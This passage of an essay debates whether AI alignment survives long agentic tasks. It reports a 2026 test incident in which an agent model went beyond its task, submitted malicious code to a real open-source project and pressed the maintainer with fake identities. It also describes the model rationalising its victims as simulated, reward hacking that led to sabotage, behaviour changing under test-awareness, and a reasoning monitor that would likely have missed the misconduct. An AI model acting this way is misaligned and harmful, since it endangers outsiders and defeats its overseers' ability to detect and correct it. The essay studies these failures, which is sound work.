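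With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, a student at the level of GPT-4 recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks, and nearly 80% when encouraged to trust its own confident answers over the teacher's labels. On predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to teaching a model good conduct, simple training usually recovered no more than about a tenth. Burns and colleagues warned that these results might overstate how well the method would work on future models. Those models might imitate human mistakes more easily than the students imitated a small model's, and current models' training text already contains examples of people doing most of these tasks.

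Later work supports both the hope and the warning. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained only on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions, which is encouraging when people can check only the easy cases. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that a student model gains most from a teacher that knows different things, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

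Each of these tasks has a correct answer, and the student gains nothing by hiding what it knows. The experiments therefore test whether a strong model can work out what its supervisors meant, but not whether it will act on that understanding, which alignment also requires.

In the 2025 Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on the company's own programming exercises. The model then misbehaved in ways nobody had trained, including attempts at sabotage. After ordinary safety training on chat-style requests, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The good conduct it learned in short conversations had not carried over to longer tasks, even though its developers knew what to look for.

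Task length also seems to change the kind of failure. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues had models attempt the same tasks repeatedly and divided their errors into a consistent part, where a model makes the same wrong choice every time, and a scattered part, where it goes wrong differently each time. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the scattered part became. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Such failures would differ from the danger Yudkowsky describes and would be easier to catch, since a system that errs inconsistently is less likely to conceal its actions well.

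### The July 2026 incident

The clearest case of a model behaving worse on a long task than in conversation came from AISI's testing. In late July 2026, the institute compared two of its simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs in total. The models had open internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. AISI found that in ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

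Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of the 19 separate actions. They came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

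Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete a hard task, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem that no permitted solution existed. That mistake doesn't fully explain the conduct, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside it. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It said such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, so in effect it had relied on good conduct carrying over.

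Mythos 5 often described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it had sincerely and reasonably believed this, the incident would mostly reflect a confusing test. AISI therefore investigated whether the evidence supported that belief and whether the belief affected what the model did.

### Answers and actions in the replays

A model can take in only so much text, so agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the original run from a summary made just before the model submitted the malicious code. Another program simulated the outside world's responses, so the model's actions could not affect anyone.

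The researchers removed misleading wording from the summary. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. At each stage they either let the model keep working or stopped it to ask about the situation.

With roughly four clarifications about the victim, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that continuing would be harmful and outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays. That is still a lot for an explicit ban, and with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

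Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued even though they said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person. Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model tested, never continued. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

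Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. It sometimes cited the system clock, which gave the year as 2026, even though that was the correct year. Sometimes it argued that no responsible test would direct an agent at a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a real stranger. That argument assumes that the test had directed it to the maintainer. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Models less capable than Mythos 5 made fewer of these arguments, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". They hypothesise that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task, but they had no access to the training records.

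When the researchers asked Mythos 5 the same question after each turn, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated the longer it worked, though nothing it had learned supported this. The failure also doesn't fit neatly into Hägele's two kinds. Only nine of the 43 original runs went wrong, which looks scattered, but once the model had settled on the attack, it kept to it in replay after replay. A test that starts every agent from scratch would measure how often the failure starts but not how hard it is to stop.

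### Newer models, and the tests they recognise

To see whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 different simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
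|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

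GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see a way to succeed, so in this narrow respect it was passively safe. A developer who looked only at final outcomes would have counted it as well behaved, but its clean record is weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. OpenAI's next two models in the table reached 7% and 32%.

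The later Anthropic models behaved better than Mythos 5, which looks like a success for correction. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a similar contrast from Anthropic's own replays, in which Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. But the later models also remarked much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Test-awareness had already been growing. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at telling when it was being tested.

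AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training.

Awareness of being tested could explain the whole improvement from Mythos 5 to Opus 5 only if Opus 5 suspected a test in nearly every run. Suppose Opus 5 has the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5, attacking in 60% of the runs it believes are real, and always behaves well when it suspects a test. To score 1% overall, it would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs. If it suspected one in 80% of runs, its rate in the remainder would be 5%, a twelfth of Mythos 5's. The calculation can't settle how often Opus 5 suspected a test, because a model may recognise one without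 writing that down, and the researchers could count only what it wrote.

GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do in a real situation. In 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could be hurt. Either way, the attacks went beyond its instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count misconduct as evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 made the same claim when a real person was involved.

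### Whether gradual progress allows correction

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks developers can keep improving their safeguards as their models improve. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him and several others who have become less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough, argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from the failures. He thinks no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models cost so much to build, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly.

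Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a broader argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They doubt that "before" and "after" are sharply divided. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them. As evidence, they say OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

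They also reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can change only an organism's genes, which hold far less information than its brain, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They compare training to a child's upbringing. Someone raised among people who all consider lending at interest immoral will very probably agree with them, so they think developers mostly get what they train for.

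The July incident offers some evidence for both sides. A serious failure appeared in a model that was too weak to do lasting damage. AISI's security staff noticed strange traffic after about three days, then stopped the agents within an hour, and later models did better, whatever the reason. This is how Barnett and his co-authors expect correction to work. The misconduct was also recognizably human, since people often talk themselves into convenient beliefs.

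But the incident weakens the claim that developers get what they train for, unless the claim also covers traits they trained by accident. Anthropic wanted a model that both respects other people and finishes difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise that the model learned the second more deeply than the first, and that the conflict showed only on long tasks. Being able to adjust every parameter helps a developer correct behaviour that appears during training, but it helps much less with behaviour that appears only in conditions the training left out.

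S.K., a LessWrong user who reposted the essay with objections between its paragraphs, replies that nobody should expect current models to attempt a takeover, whatever their aims, because they could not survive without people and so would gain nothing from it. S.K. also points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company improves its models step by step. Its staff don't notice that one version is misaligned, because it no longer reasons in text they can read, and that version helps build the next. Gradual progress lets people correct a fault only if they can see it.

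This reply is stronger now than when S.K. wrote it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the monitor reads the model's written reasoning, which presented its actions as acceptable.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about gradual progress by comparing AI to a captive dragon. They argue that it makes little difference how slowly the dragon grows if it means to burn its keepers once it is big enough. Barnett and his co-authors object that an invented animal proves nothing about AI. They are right, but the comparison shows what the two sides disagree about. Slow growth helps if an AI's aims show in its behaviour as it becomes more capable, but not if the AI has a reason to conceal them.

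Leike cautions that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models are not really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods, also thinks the crucial difficulty will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Part of his answer is the "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they can study it and try out cures. Yudkowsky considered this approach in point 13. He accepted that it would help if people foresaw every later problem, produced each one early and found cures that still worked when the real problem appeared, but he doubted that they could do all of that.

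### Observations that would favour each side

Most everyday good conduct does little to decide the dispute, because both sides predict it. Suppose those who think a model's good conduct runs deep expect it to behave well in 99% of ordinary conversations, and those who think it is shallow expect 97%. Someone who finds the two views equally likely and then sees one good conversation should move from 50% to about 50.5% in favour of the first. Millions more conversations add less evidence than they would if they were independent, since they all leave the same conditions untested.

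Now suppose the model works for days on a hard task where breaking a rule would help, and has no sign that anybody is testing it. Good conduct might be 95% likely under the first theory and 40% likely under the second. A single clean run would then move the same person from 50% to 70%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a few such tests can provide more evidence than a very large number of conversations. Test-awareness greatly weakens that evidence, because a model that recognises the test will pass it under either theory.

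Parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory make predictions about weaker systems, or can be made to, although Barnett and his co-authors call the theory unfalsifiable because it makes none. If problems do arrive without warning, testers should find some serious kind of misconduct in a new model and no trace of it when they go back and run the right test on earlier models. The July conduct does not fit that description well. Opus 4.8 showed it in 8% of simulated runs, and would probably have shown it more often if it had not run out of room for text in 153 of its 200. Testing could have given a warning, but nobody ran the test until after the incident.

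Yudkowsky also predicts that problems will return after an early repair, and that several will appear together when abilities rise quickly. If gradual correction works, a repair made on one generation of models should keep working on the next, more capable one. Developers could check this by keeping every past failure as a permanent test and running it on each new model, in conditions copied closely from real use. If failure rates stay low through two or three large jumps in ability, including in runs where the models show no suspicion of a test, the optimists will have evidence that current models cannot yet provide. If the old failures return in a subtler form each time, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view, found while people could still act on it.

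In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed case. That is mildly encouraging about sabotage, but it would not have helped anyone foresee what Mythos 5 did, because the agent in July was trying to do the job its developers had given it, not to undermine them.
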